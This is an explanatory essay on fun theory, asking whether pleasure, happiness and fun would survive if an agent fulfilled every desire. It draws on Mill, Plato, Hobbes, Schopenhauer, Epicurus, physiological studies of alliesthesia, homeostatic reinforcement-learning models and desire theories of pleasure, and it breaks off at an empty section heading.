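# Fun theory: would pleasure and fun still make sense if an agent fulfilled every desire?

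## The question, and the terms it needs

Fun theory is the study of what would make life enjoyable in a future where people can have almost anything they want. The name is recent and comes from writing about advanced artificial intelligence, but the problem is older. It concerns what pleasure, happiness and fun are, and whether people would still have any once they could have everything they desired.

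The English philosopher John Stuart Mill ran into this problem in the autumn of 1826, when he was 20. Mill recalls in his *Autobiography* that since his mid-teens he had had one object in life, "to be a reformer of the world". He had rested his happiness on this goal because it was so large that he could always make progress towards it without ever completing it. Then he asked himself whether he would be happy if all his "objects in life were realized" and every reform he hoped for came about at that instant. His answer was "No!", and he spent the following winter in what a modern reader would call a depression.

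Mill's "No!" is thin evidence about what happens when people get what they want. By his own account, he was already in a dull state in which the things that usually pleased him did not, so the answer may have been a symptom. He also writes that the end "had ceased to charm", so he was imagining the fulfilment of wants he had mostly lost. The account is also late and guarded. *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness* mentions a draft from 1853–54, more than 25 years after the crisis, from which Mill later cut words that gave emotional colour to his relationship with his father.

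The general form of Mill's question has lasted. He suspected that the flaw in his life was a flaw in life itself. He asked whether, if the reformers succeeded and everyone were free and physically comfortable, the pleasures of life, "no longer kept up by struggle and privation", would cease to be pleasures. Two years later he found relief in Wordsworth's poems, which gave him a pleasure that, as far as he could tell, had nothing to do with struggle and would grow richer as the human condition improved. One man's report about one kind of pleasure can't show that most people would find the same, but it is evidence against the view that every pleasure depends on some hardship.

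### Three agents

A desire-fulfilling agent would be far more capable than Mill's reformers. It is an agent, perhaps a very advanced AI, that is able and disposed to bring about whatever a person wants. If it succeeds completely, the person reaches saturation, which means the agent fulfils every desire as it arises, or before. *Fun Theory*, an entry on the community blog LessWrong, records the obvious objection that if superhuman machines "take care of our every need", no challenge will remain and no fun either.

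But taking care of a need could mean several things. A *granting agent* waits until you want something, then provides it. When you feel thirsty and want water, it gives you a glass, though you may have wanted it for only a second. Mill's thought experiment is of this kind, with all the wants granted at once.

A *pre-empting agent* gets in earlier. It keeps you so well hydrated that you never feel thirst and never form a wish for water.

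A *reshaping agent* changes the person and leaves the world as it is. If you want a promotion that has gone to a colleague, the agent changes you so that you stop wanting it, or so that you want the job you already have.

In each case the person ends up with no unfulfilled wants, so the three are easy to confuse. But Mill's bad winter suggests a problem with the last two. He had lost nearly all his wants, and he was dejected, taking no delight in the general good or in anything else. Having no frustrated desires does not by itself make someone content, so an agent that prevents or removes wants would have to supply something more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who named fun theory, also treats the cases differently. His *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) objects to imagined futures full of buttons that do things for people, but it treats tampering with minds and emotions as far more fraught than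 changing people's surroundings.

Wireheading means producing pleasure or reward directly in the brain, without the events that normally cause it. It fits none of the categories above. A wireheaded person may feel wonderful without ever getting the glass of water.

### What it would mean for pleasure to stop making sense

A doubt that pleasure would be "coherent" if every desire were fulfilled could be conceptual, psychological, or about aims, and different evidence bears on each.

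The conceptual worry is that the word "pleasure" would no longer apply to anything. Nobody can rescue anybody in a world without danger, because danger is part of what a rescue is. If some lack or unmet want is likewise part of what pleasure is, then a world without lacks contains no pleasure, and no engineering could add it. We can settle this only by arguing about what pleasure is.

The psychological worry is that beings like us might not be able to keep feeling pleasure, even if the concept still made sense. For example, a family moves to a house by the sea and within a year has more or less stopped noticing the view. They could enjoy it every morning for forty years without any contradiction, but people tend not to. This tendency is a fact about human minds, so experiments can provide evidence about it, and it could change if our minds did.

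Another question is whether pleasure is a sensible goal. Even if pleasure could last forever, it could still be the wrong thing to build a future around, either because other things matter more or because pursuing it prevents people from getting it. Mill came to hold the second view. He still thought happiness was the purpose of life, but he believed people reach it only by aiming at something else.

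Mill's phrase "cease to be pleasures" could express either the conceptual worry or the psychological one. The difference matters because a powerful enough agent could repair a psychological failure by changing the brain, but could not repair a conceptual one.

### Getting what you want, and feeling that you have

Talk of "satisfied" desires often blurs the difference between fulfilment and felt satisfaction. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) gives the standard definition, on which a desire is fulfilled when the thing wanted happens, whether or not the person feels anything. Felt satisfaction is an experience that may or may not follow. If you hope that an old friend has recovered from an illness, and she has but nobody tells you, your desire is fulfilled and you go on worrying. Felt satisfaction can also occur without fulfilment. A football fan who leaves early, sure that the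 team has won, can enjoy the whole journey home before hearing that a late goal prevented the win.

So even if an agent fulfils every desire, we can't yet say how anyone will feel. Some philosophers find this gap between fulfilment and feeling hard to accept in a theory of what is good for people. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends a version of the theory on which fulfilment benefits a person only while they are aware both that they want something to be the case and that it is the case. If that is right, an agent that fulfils people's desires without their knowledge does them no good until they find out.

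"Whatever a person wants" also needs qualifying. In one of Heathwood's examples, a skier wants snow in the mountains only for the sake of her coming trip. It snows, but she has had to cancel, so she gets what she wanted and is no better off. The usual fix is to count only what a person wants for its own sake.

That doesn't help with the next case, in which a man craves a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Many philosophers count what he would want if he knew and vividly appreciated the facts. Heathwood instead counts his actual desire. He argues that eating the pie is good for the man in itself, and is a bad idea overall only because the illness will frustrate so many of his other desires. A desire-fulfilling agent therefore can't consider any desire in isolation, because fulfilling one may frustrate many others.

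Heathwood takes a further case from the philosopher James Griffin, who had never acquired the taste for caviar. A fully informed Griffin might love caviar, but serving it to the actual Griffin would not benefit him, because he would get nothing out of it without training his palate. This is a particular problem for a pre-empting agent, because it has to act on wants that people do not have yet, and in some cases slowly coming to want a thing is what makes it enjoyable.

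### Pleasure, happiness and fun

Pleasure here means enjoying an experience while it lasts, such as a hot bath on a cold evening. What makes the bath pleasant is disputed. It might be the relief from cold, the bather's desire to be feeling just this, or simply the way it feels.

"Happiness" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes that in ordinary talk it often means a short-lived state, frequently contentment, as in "You look happy today". Philosophers more often apply it to a whole life. A few will call a life happy because of the good things it contained, even if the person was miserable most of the time, though the entry says this usage is likely to confuse. Psychologists usually mean contentment or satisfaction with life, which they measure by asking people. This can differ greatly from pleasure. Parents up with a newborn at four in the morning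 feel very little pleasure, but if surveyed at lunchtime they might well report being very satisfied with their lives.

*Life satisfaction and its discontents*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, a wellbeing research organisation, argues that theories based on life satisfaction are really desire theories, concerned with what people want for their lives overall. If so, fulfilling every desire should bring happiness in the sense of life satisfaction almost automatically, at least to people who know their desires have been fulfilled. The argument doesn't settle whether they would also feel much pleasure.

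Fun is narrower than pleasure. In fun theory, it means enjoyment of an activity that offers novelty, challenge and something to learn. Learning to juggle is fun, even though most of the throws fail, while a hot bath is pleasant but not fun. If an agent fulfilled every desire, pleasure might therefore survive without fun, so an argument that pleasure would survive doesn't show that fun would too.

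### Two theories of a good life

None of this explains what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) calls this wellbeing, meaning what is good for someone in itself, unlike wealth, which is good only for what it gets you. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, it sorts theories of wellbeing into three families. On one, the objective list view, some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. The other two matter more here because each identifies something that a desire-fulfilling agent might be trying to produce.

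Hedonism is the view that pleasure alone is good in itself for a person and pain alone bad. It differs from the psychological claim that people always pursue their own pleasure, and a hedonist can reject that claim and think that people pursue many things that do them no good. The desire theory of welfare holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. The two theories usually agree, since people mostly want what they enjoy, but they disagree about cases like an undiscovered affair. A husband wants his wife to be faithful, but she isn't, and he never finds out or notices any difference. Hedonism implies that he has lost nothing, while the desire theory implies that his life is going worse than he thinks because his desire is unfulfilled.

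How good saturation is on the desire theory depends on how the theory evaluates a life, although fulfilling every desire seems good almost by definition. Heathwood explains that a life can be judged by the sum of its fulfilments and frustrations, or by whether the person is leading the life they most want to lead. A granting agent does very well on the sum. A pre-empting agent that stops a want from forming also prevents its fulfilment, so that want neither raises nor lowers the sum. A reshaping agent could produce an enormous sum by planting desires that are trivially easy to fulfil, which is a reason to distrust the sum. On the whole-life version, the pre-empting and reshaping agents might do very badly, if the person would have recoiled from such a life when they could still judge it with their own desires.

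Hedonism gives no verdict on any of the three until somebody works out how much pleasure a saturated life would contain.

### Fun theory and Orwell's complaint

Yudkowsky was already using the name in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), a web page that opens with questions about whether eternal life would be boring, whether people would ever run out of fun, and what sort of emotions a mind needs to have any. He later replaced it with a series of blog posts, most of them written between December 2008 and January 2009, which locate fun in novelty, challenge and one's own effort. He wrote them partly because critics were using the prospect of endless boredom to argue against extending human life and against hoping for a much better future. Few people will work towards a better future if nobody can picture one worth living in.

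That last point had a famous precedent in George Orwell, who, writing as John Freeman (1943) in the British weekly *Tribune*, complained that every attempt to describe permanent happiness had failed. He doubted that anyone wanted to live in H. G. Wells's imagined world without war, dirt or overwork. The rational horses in *Gulliver's Travels* struck him as dreary and chiefly concerned with avoiding fuss, and he thought the Christian heaven, as usually portrayed, would attract nobody. His last example was Bruegel's painting of the Land of the Sluggard, where three fat men lie asleep while roast pork comes up to be eaten of its own accord. The scene is close to life under a pre-empting agent, and Orwell thought it showed that the idea of an everlasting good time was empty.

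Orwell contrasted all this with the Cratchits, the poor family in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. They are convincingly happy, he argued, because for once they have enough to eat, and because Christmas comes only once a year. He concluded that people cannot describe happiness, and perhaps cannot imagine it, except by comparing it with something worse.

This is weaker evidence about happiness itself than it first looks. Orwell surveyed books and pictures, and a state that is dull to read about need not be dull to live in. Yudkowsky made roughly this reply in 2002, arguing that human emotions are adapted to a hostile universe, so a story set in a much friendlier one may leave present-day readers cold even if its inhabitants are enjoying themselves. *31 Laws of Fun* adds that people tend to picture the moment of hearing the good news, when they should picture an ordinary day long afterwards.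 Never having to work again sounds marvellous to an exhausted peasant but may be much less fun two months later. Orwell also pointed out that heaven was a place of endless rest for people who were overworked, and that the contrast stops operating once the bliss is eternal. The two men agree that contrast wears off but disagree about whether anything can take its place. Yudkowsky thought something could, while Orwell was content to leave the matter there, remarking that happiness had so far been a by-product and might always remain one, and that socialists should aim at human brotherhood instead.

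Orwell compared the makers of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache. He was mocking the man, but some philosophers have held that the man is basically right about pleasure. If so, an agent that prevented every toothache would leave him with nothing to enjoy.

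## The view that pleasure is the relief of a want

On the relief view, pleasure is, or requires, the removal of a lack or an unmet want. Much ordinary experience fits this view. Water tastes best when we are thirsty, and even a hard chair feels good after a ten-mile walk.

### Plato's jars

In Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Socrates talks to Callicles, an Athenian who thinks the best life has large appetites and the means to satisfy them. Socrates asks him to imagine two men, each with a set of jars for wine, honey, milk and other things that are hard to get. One man's jars are sound, so once he has filled them he gives them no more thought. The other man's jars leak, and he must refill them day and night or suffer terribly. Socrates suggests that the first man is happier.

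In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles disagrees. He says that a man who has filled his jars has no pleasure left and lives "like a stone", with neither joy nor pain. He thinks a pleasant life depends on having as much as possible flowing in.

Socrates answers that if a lot flows in, a lot must also flow out, so the holes must be large. He compares this life to that of the plover, a bird that drinks water and then ejects it. He also asks whether a man with an itch could live happily by scratching it all his life. Callicles, whose view commits him to this answer, says yes.

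These replies make Callicles' ideal look undignified, but they don't show that full jars give anyone pleasure. In this exchange Socrates never says they do, only that the man with sound jars is at ease. He and Callicles are arguing about whether a life without the pleasure of filling could still be the happier one.

A pre-empting agent keeps every jar full, which Callicles thinks would leave the owner living like a stone. A granting agent lets the level drop until the owner wants more, then refills the jar. Callicles could enjoy that, though an agent that responded at once would never let him get very thirsty.

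### Hobbes and Schopenhauer on the end of desire

In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes writes that a person whose desires have ended can no more live than one whose senses and imagination have stopped. He describes happiness in this life, which he calls felicity, as a continual progress of desire from one object to the next, where getting the first is only a step towards getting the second. In an earlier chapter, he defines felicity as continual success in obtaining whatever one desires from time to time.

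By that definition, a granting agent would make people about as happy as human beings can be. It might also calm them. Hobbes thought that people seek ever more power partly because they can't secure what they have without acquiring more, and a completely reliable agent would remove that reason.

But Hobbes only partly supports the relief view. He says that "desire" implies the absence of its object, while "love" usually names the same passion when the object is present, and that some delight accompanies both. So enjoyment need not stop when the wanted thing arrives. He also ranks curiosity above bodily pleasures, because the delight of producing knowledge lasts, while bodily pleasures are intense but short. He claims that living people always desire something, but this does not mean that all their enjoyment relieves a want.

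The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer made the stronger claim, in *The World as Will and Idea*, that a wish comes before every pleasure, and that a wish is a felt lack and so a kind of pain. On his view, satisfaction ends the wish, and the pleasure ends with it. The person has gained only relief from the pain, and is back where they were before the wish arose. He therefore calls satisfaction "negative", meaning that it consists in the absence of something bad. This would explain why people hardly notice their health until they lose it.

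Schopenhauer also imagined a world where every wish came true as soon as it arose, and in *The Essays of Arthur Schopenhauer* he asks how people there would pass the time. In another translation, in *Selected readings on Suffering and the Wisdom of Life*, turkeys fly around already roasted and lovers find each other without delay. He predicts that some people would die of boredom or hang themselves and others would fight and kill, until people had caused themselves more suffering than nature causes them now.

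The land of plenty doesn't fulfill every desire, because its bored inhabitants still want something to do. Schopenhauer classes boredom as a form of suffering, and he says the happiness of a life should be measured by how free it has been from suffering. He would therefore have no ground for complaint if an agent relieved boredom too. The example supports a prediction about restless human beings, but it is little evidence about what pleasure is.

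Schopenhauer's own examples also count against his claim that a wish comes before every pleasure. The same section of *The World as Will and Idea* allows for a happiness that no want precedes, that of someone absorbed in the beauty of nature without wanting anything from it. He calls this the only pure happiness, though he thinks it can last only for moments. In the essay, he says the best human pleasures come from hope and anticipation. But people enjoy looking forward to a holiday they haven't yet had. He replies that the more they look forward to a thing, the less they enjoy it when it comes. Even if that's right, the pleasure of anticipation came before any relief.

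### Bodily need in the laboratory

The physiologist Michel Cabanac gave the relief view its best experimental support. Cabanac (1991) reviews experiments in which volunteers rated how pleasant a stimulus felt in different bodily states. Chilled people found moderate warmth on the skin pleasant and cold unpleasant, and overheated people found the reverse. Once their body temperature returned to normal, all the stimuli felt more or less neutral. Similarly, people enjoyed a flavour when they were hungry but found it neutral or unpleasant when they were full. Cabanac named this dependence on the body's state "alliesthesia", from Greek words for changed sensation.

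Whether warmth feels pleasant seems to depend on how far the body is from its target temperature. *The Response of Human Thermal Sensation and Its Prediction to Temperature Step-Change* gives the example of a person whose core temperature is 37.5°C. Warmth on the skin will be unpleasant if the body's target is the usual 37°C, but pleasant if a fever has raised the target to 38°C.

A later paper, *Effect of time-of-day on human dynamic thermal perception*, reports that people can feel thermal pleasure even when their core temperature hasn't changed, as long as their skin has drifted from its neutral temperature or some local discomfort suddenly stops. This pleasure is still relief, but from a smaller and more superficial lack than the one Cabanac had in mind.

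Cabanac also argued that pleasure is a common currency for comparing different needs. In one experiment, people in swimsuits walked on a treadmill at 3 km/h in a chamber kept between 5 and 25°C, on slopes of up to 24 per cent. They rated the pleasantness of the temperature and of the exercise separately. In other sessions, the experimenters fixed either the slope or the temperature and let the walkers adjust the other. The walkers generally chose settings where the two ratings added up to the most pleasure or the least displeasure, and they chose colder air when the slope was steep. This is some evidence that different kinds of pleasure and discomfort can be added on one scale.

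The experiments concern only heat, food and exertion, and they do not show that music or friendship works in the same way. They also describe how animals like us happen to be built, so they bear on the psychological worry but not the conceptual one. Even in bodily cases, pleasure does not always change with need. In *Hypothalamic Cooling Elicits Eating*, cooling a region deep in the brain made rats eat but did not change their facial signs of pleasure at tastes, an early hint that wanting and liking are separate processes.

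### Reward as a shrinking deficit

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, put the relief idea into mathematics. Their model combines homeostasis, the body's habit of keeping things like temperature and blood sugar within narrow bounds, with reinforcement learning, a theory of how an animal learns to collect as much reward as it can. Each bodily quantity has a set point, its ideal level. "Drive", written D, measures how far the body is from its set points. The reward from any event is the fall in drive that it causes:

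r = D(now) − D(next)

Suppose an animal's energy store has a set point of 100, and its drive is the number of units by which the store differs from 100.

| Event | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A meal takes the store from 70 to 90 | 30 | 10 | +20 |
| The store stays at 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The store falls from 100 to 80 | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| A meal takes it from 80 back to 100 | 20 | 0 | +20 |

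On this view, staying full gives no pleasure, as Callicles said. Getting hungry and then eating gives no net pleasure either, because hunger subtracts 20 units and eating adds 20.

The same result holds for any numbers. If the drive at successive moments is D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on, the rewards are D₀ − D₁, then D₁ − D₂, then D₂ − D₃. When you add them up, each intermediate value is subtracted once and added once, which leaves the first drive minus the last. Over a full cycle those are equal, so the total is zero, however many feasts the cycle contained. An animal that starts at 70 can gain a total reward of at most 30 over its whole life, the size of its initial deficit.

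Discounting makes things slightly worse. Animals tend to count a reward for less the later it comes, and the model represents this by multiplying each reward by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a fall to 80 costs 20 now, but a refill one step later is worth only 18, so the cycle totals −2. If the animal has to wait five steps for its meal, the refill is worth about 11.8 and the total is about −8.2. For any path that ends at the set point, Keramati and Gutkin derive this rule:

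total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × S

Here S is the sum of the drives after each step, discounted in the same way. If the animal starts at its set point, D₀ is zero and any departure from that point gives it a negative total.

The proof was meant to show that an animal seeking discounted reward will also keep its body stable. Such an animal does best to reach its set point quickly and stay there, whereas without discounting it would be indifferent between staying close to the set point and taking a detour that nearly killed it, provided both ended in the same place. But an animal that stays at its set point gets no further reward, so if reward is pleasure, an animal following the best strategy for getting pleasure will eventually stop feeling any.

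The model also explains why animals learn to prevent deficits. It reproduces an experiment in which animals received a signal before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature faded, because the animals had learned to warm themselves at the signal. When the experimenters withheld the alcohol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal. An animal that learned to do this for all its needs would pre-empt its own deficits.

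Reward in the model is a signal an animal uses to learn what to do, which isn't the same as felt pleasure. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the model to the brain's dopamine responses to salt, which depend on the animal's need for it, but a dopamine response isn't an enjoyment either. The zero total would carry over to pleasure only if growing hungry felt exactly as bad as eating feels good. That seems false, because most people barely notice the five hours between lunch and dinner and then enjoy dinner a good deal.

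Plato's later dialogue, the *Philebus*, suggests a reason. Plato's Socrates concludes there that only great changes in us cause pleasure or pain, not small or moderate ones. If the jar leaks slowly and fills quickly, its owner may feel the filling but not the leak, so a cycle of leaking and filling can bring more pleasure than pain.

This affects how fast a granting agent should work. Keramati and Gutkin favour a drive that grows faster than the distance from the set point. If the drive is the square of that distance and the set point is 100, one meal that restores a person from 80 is worth 400. If the agent instead corrects every one-unit dip, twenty refills are worth 1 each, or 20 in total. Both patterns total zero when the falls are counted as losses, but a person who feels only the refills gets twenty times as much from waiting for the meal.

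The model also needs changes to fit the facts about eating and drinking. Thirsty animals will learn to peck a key that puts water in their mouths, but not one that sends the same water straight to their stomachs, although both reduce the need. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by supposing that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much a mouthful will help. Saccharin, which has no calories, is attractive because its taste makes the brain overestimate how much it will help. On this account, reward follows apparent relief, even when the animal's need isn't reduced.

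Then there is cake. People eat it when they are full, so the model adds a bonus, T, for very tasty food:

r = D(now) − D(next) + T

If T is 8 and a slice takes the store from 100 to 105, the reward is 0 − 5 + 8, or 3, even though there was no deficit to relieve. A defender of the relief view can point out that, for one form of the drive, the bonus is mathematically equivalent to a higher set point, so the cake does relieve a deficit. But the set point is higher only because the cake is nice, so the deficit can't be what makes the cake nice.

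Keramati and Gutkin say their theory doesn't yet cover rewards that no bodily system regulates, such as company and novelty. Fun depends heavily on novelty, so the theory would leave fun unexplained even if it accounted perfectly for food and warmth.

### Smells, learning and the painless life

The relief view is older than Plato's *Philebus*. In that dialogue, Socrates mentions people who hold that what others call pleasures are "all of them only avoidances of pain", but he disagrees with them. He accepts that many pleasures are partly relief from distress, but sets apart a class of true pleasures, including the enjoyment of beautiful colours and shapes, of sounds and of most smells. The want that comes before these pleasures is painless and unconscious, while the enjoyment is plainly felt. He also includes learning, when no hunger for knowledge comes first. He observes that forgetting something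 isn't painful in itself, though a person who thinks about it afterwards may regret the loss.

Someone who turns a corner and smells a lime tree in flower can enjoy the smell without having missed it. A relief theorist could say that the person had a lack they didn't notice, and Plato's talk of an unconscious want leaves room for this. The example refutes the view if a lack has to be felt, so the theorist must allow unfelt lacks and find some way to detect them other than by the pleasure itself. For hunger, a doctor can measure blood sugar, but nobody has found a comparable test for a lack of lime blossom. Without one, the hidden lack explains nothing, and a pre-empting agent could still give people pleasure by planting lime trees.

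The philosopher Epicurus, who lived about a generation after Plato, had a different answer to Callicles. He agreed that removing pain is central to pleasure but denied that pleasure stops when the pain has gone. His *Principal Doctrines* place the upper limit of pleasure at the removal of all pain. Once the pain of want has gone, bodily pleasure can vary but cannot increase. Ancient accounts of his view distinguish the pleasure of drinking, which is a process, from the pleasure of not being thirsty, which is a stable condition. So for Epicurus, the man with full jars has the greatest possible pleasure. A pre-empting agent would suit Epicurus well, though he thought the necessary wants were easy enough to meet without one.

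Epicurus's rivals the Cyrenaics, who were fellow hedonists, replied that freedom from pain was the condition of someone asleep. Plato had already raised a similar objection. In the *Philebus*, Socrates distinguishes a pleasant life, a painful life and a life that is neither, and gets his companion to agree that freedom from pain is different from pleasure. Plato and the Cyrenaics are right on this point, because a stone is also free from pain, so the absence of pain can't be enough. Epicurus's view also requires someone who is awake and finds the painless condition good.

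People do seem to find it good to have no unmet wants. A woman sits in her garden after lunch, wants nothing she hasn't got, and finds it lovely. Epicurus would say she is enjoying her freedom from want, while a critic might say she is enjoying the sun and the birdsong, which are pleasant in their own right. Either explanation is a problem for Callicles, because she is enjoying herself with no apparent unmet want. He could insist that the sun is relieving a chill too slight for her to notice, but then he would have to give us the same test as the man who says we lack lime blossom.

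### Is a fulfilled desire better than none?

The philosopher Christoph Fehige defended a modern view related to Schopenhauer's in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998). His position, antifrustrationism, is that a frustrated desire is bad, but a fulfilled desire is no better than having no desire at all. This is a claim about value, whereas the relief view is about what pleasure is. On both views, getting what you want only returns you to the neutral state you would be in without the want.

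In Fehige's main example, we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. She now has a fulfilled desire that she didn't have before, but it is hard to believe we have done her any good.

Most people will agree about Kate. If we add up fulfilled desires, an agent that can reshape desires can raise the total by creating desires that are easy to fulfill. Antifrustrationism also avoids this problem, because it gives the agent no credit for creating them.

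But suppose the pill gives Kate a love of string quartets, and a good quartet plays every week at the end of her road. She goes for years and has a wonderful time. It is no longer obvious that she has gained nothing, because she now enjoys something, while in the first story she may never even think about the tree. The tree example may therefore show only that fulfilment without enjoyment is worth little. To conclude that Kate gains nothing from the quartets either, Fehige would have to say that her enjoyment was just the removal of a craving that the pill had created. That assumes the relief view, so the tree example gives it no independent support.

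Antifrustrationism also gives implausible results when we compare whole lives. Take someone who lives happily to ninety and gets nearly everything she ever wanted, except that she never sees the northern lights. Her life contains one frustrated desire. A person who slept dreamlessly from birth and never wanted anything would have none, so on this theory the sleeper's life is better. A defender can reply that it would still be wrong to put the happy woman to sleep, because she wants to go on living and to have a rich life, and sleep would frustrate those desires. But this reply covers only people who already have such desires, and doesn't explain what would be wrong with an agent that stopped them from forming. On this theory, such an agent should produce people who want nothing, since satisfying a new desire is no better than never having it, and frustrating it is worse. That is a strong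 reason to reject the theory as a general account of what is good for people, even if it is right about the tree.

Kate in the concert hall has no unmet wants, but she still wants to be hearing the music she is hearing. Hobbes would have called this love, because the thing she desires is present. If pleasure depends on this kind of desire, it doesn't require a prior lack, and an agent could fulfil the desire for as long as the music lasted without ending either the desire or the pleasure.

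## The view that pleasure is wanting what one is feeling

On the desire theory of pleasure, an experience is pleasant because the person having it wants, for its own sake, to be having it. If Kate enjoys hearing a quartet, for example, she enjoys it because she wants to be hearing it.

The theory appeals to people mainly because pleasures are so unlike one another. A massage gives a feeling of pressure, sunbathing gives a feeling of warmth, and fresh bread has a pleasant smell. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, can find no single feeling that these pleasures share, and argues that what they have in common is that the person wants to be having them. The theory also explains why pleasantness and unpleasantness are opposites, since wanting to feel something is the opposite of wanting not to feel it. Two sensations can differ without being opposites, as with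 middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo.

### Building the definition

Heathwood starts with a crude version of the theory, in which a sensation is a pleasure whenever the person wants it to occur. But someone cleaning a cut with rubbing alcohol may want to feel the sting because it shows that the alcohol is working, even though the sting isn't pleasant. So, as with the skier's wish for snow, the theory has to count only what the person wants for its own sake.

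The next problem is timing. A man who loved a sugary cereal as a child wants to taste it again, but when he does, he finds it far too sweet to enjoy. He wanted that taste for its own sake, and he got it. The desire that matters must therefore be one he still has while tasting the cereal.

Even that isn't enough. Imagine a man who longs to smell roses and is in fact smelling them, but hasn't noticed. The desire and the smell occur together, and he gets nothing out of it. Heathwood's diagnosis is that the man wants some smell of roses or other, when his desire would have to be about the particular smell he is having. You can want a sensation in that way only if you are directly aware of it. The finished definition is this:

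A sensation is a pleasure at a given moment if and only if, at that moment, the person feeling it wants it to be occurring, for its own sake.

On this view, pleasure doesn't require an earlier want, since you can start wanting the smell of lime blossom the moment you notice it. An agent that met desires before they arose could therefore please people with lime trees, but not by keeping them hydrated, because a person who is never thirsty usually has no sensation of being hydrated to want.

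Heathwood concedes that the matching theory of pain fails. It says that pain is a feeling one wants to be rid of, but people want to be rid of a mild itch and nobody calls that painful. He turned the theory into one of unpleasantness instead, and he argues that unpleasantness is what matters morally. He imagines a torturer who carefully avoids causing pain, relying instead on itchy sweaters, rotten food and holding people's heads under water. An agent instructed only to prevent pain could treat people the same way.

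### One warm bath

A woman comes home cold and wants a hot bath. She wants a kind of sensation, since the particular warmth doesn't exist yet. If she enjoys looking forward to the bath, she is enjoying the anticipation, which she is already feeling.

When she gets in, she feels a particular warmth and wants to be feeling it, so it is a pleasure. Ten minutes later she is no longer cold. On the relief view most of the pleasure should have gone, but on the desire theory it lasts as long as she wants to be feeling the warmth. After half an hour the water is just as warm, but she has had enough and wants to get out, and the warmth no longer pleases her.

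Later that evening she is glad she had the bath. She no longer feels the warmth, so her gladness can't be a sensory pleasure, and the definition above doesn't cover it.

### Being pleased about things

Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, offers a wider theory, on which a person is pleased that something is so when they want it to be so for its own sake and believe that it is. He calls this combination the subjective satisfaction of desire. The belief can be false, as in his example of Al Gore, who for a time took delight in winning an election he wrongly believed he had won.

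The strength of the pleasure is the strength of the desire. Heathwood, in *Happiness and desire satisfaction*, starts from the same idea to work out how happy somebody is at a given moment:

happiness now = total strength of the wants they believe are met − total strength of their aversions to things they believe are so

Both totals include only what is on the person's mind at the time. Suppose a woman wants the sun to be shining, with strength 3, and sees that it is. She is also averse, with strength 5, to her brother not returning her calls. Her score is −2, so she is unhappy overall, though she is happy about the sun.

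At saturation the second total falls to zero, because nothing she is averse to is happening. Every want on her mind adds to the first total, as long as she knows it has been met. She therefore has the most pleasure her wants allow, but that may not be much. If her only want has strength 3 and is met, she scores 3. Somebody with met wants of strengths 10, 8 and 6 scores 19, even while something they are averse to with strength 5 is happening. An agent that wanted people to be very happy would have to leave them with strong wants, or encourage some, as well as meeting the ones they had.

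If pleasure is the subjective satisfaction of desire, then hedonism and the desire theory of welfare need not conflict. In Heathwood's view, the best hedonism counts everything a person is pleased about, and the best desire theory counts every desire the person believes is met. These are the same things, so he concludes that the two theories are one. They no longer disagree about the husband who never discovers his wife's affair, because he believes his desire for a faithful wife is met, and both theories count that in his favour.

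Alarmingly, this implies that an agent could benefit people as much by convincing them that they had what they wanted as by giving it to them. Heathwood accepts that a deceived life can be high in welfare, and thinks we look down on it because it does badly by other measures, such as dignity or achievement. Anyone who disagrees can amend both theories to require that the belief be true. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends something close to the amended version.

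### Can you want what you already have?

All of this assumes that people can want a thing while they have it. Thomas Aquinas thought this was as impossible as remembering what is happening now, and the philosopher L. W. Sumner holds that desires are always about the future. If they are right, nobody has sensory pleasure on Heathwood's definition, whether they are saturated or not.

Heathwood replies with the case of a miser whose dirty car is parked outside when it starts to rain. A neighbour guesses that the miser would rather have it in the garage, but he is hoping for a free wash and says he wants it right where it is. Massin (2008), in *The Irreducibility of Pleasure to Desire*, objects that the miser is either expressing approval, which isn't a desire, or wants the car to stay there, which is a desire about the next few minutes.

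The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that pleasure is wanting an experience to continue. Massin shows that, on this view, no experience would be pleasant while it was happening. When the woman first gets into the bath, she wants the warmth to go on, but that want is about the next moment, not about the warmth she is feeling now. The same is true at every later moment.

Heathwood thinks the dispute is largely about a word. He is right that people can be in favour of what they already have, and whether we call that attitude "desire", as he does, can't affect how pleasant life would be if every desire were fulfilled. People enjoy baths while they are in them, so if desire did end as soon as its object arrived, we should conclude that his theory was false rather than that fulfilling every desire would end pleasure.

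Massin distinguishes Heathwood's theory, on which pleasures are the objects of desires, from a second theory, on which pleasure is the experience of a desire being satisfied. In the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's modern version of the second theory, to be pleased is to represent a net increase in how well one's desires are satisfied, compared with what one expected.

If Schroeder were right, life would be bleak once every desire was satisfied, because no further increase in satisfaction would be possible and a perfectly reliable agent would never do better than people expected. An agent that let small wants arise and then met them would make increases possible, but people would expect them every time.

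Massin gives good reasons to doubt that all pleasure is like this. Someone who takes a warm bath for the first time enjoys it without having wanted one before. Schroeder can say that they had a general, unconscious desire to keep warm without using much energy. But keeping still would satisfy that desire too, and keeping still isn't a pleasure. It is also unclear why noticing that a desire has been met should feel good. Schroeder's account fits good news much better than it fits baths. If it is true only of good news, then saturation would deprive people of the pleasure of good news, but they could still enjoy a warm bath.

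### Warm wants and cold ones

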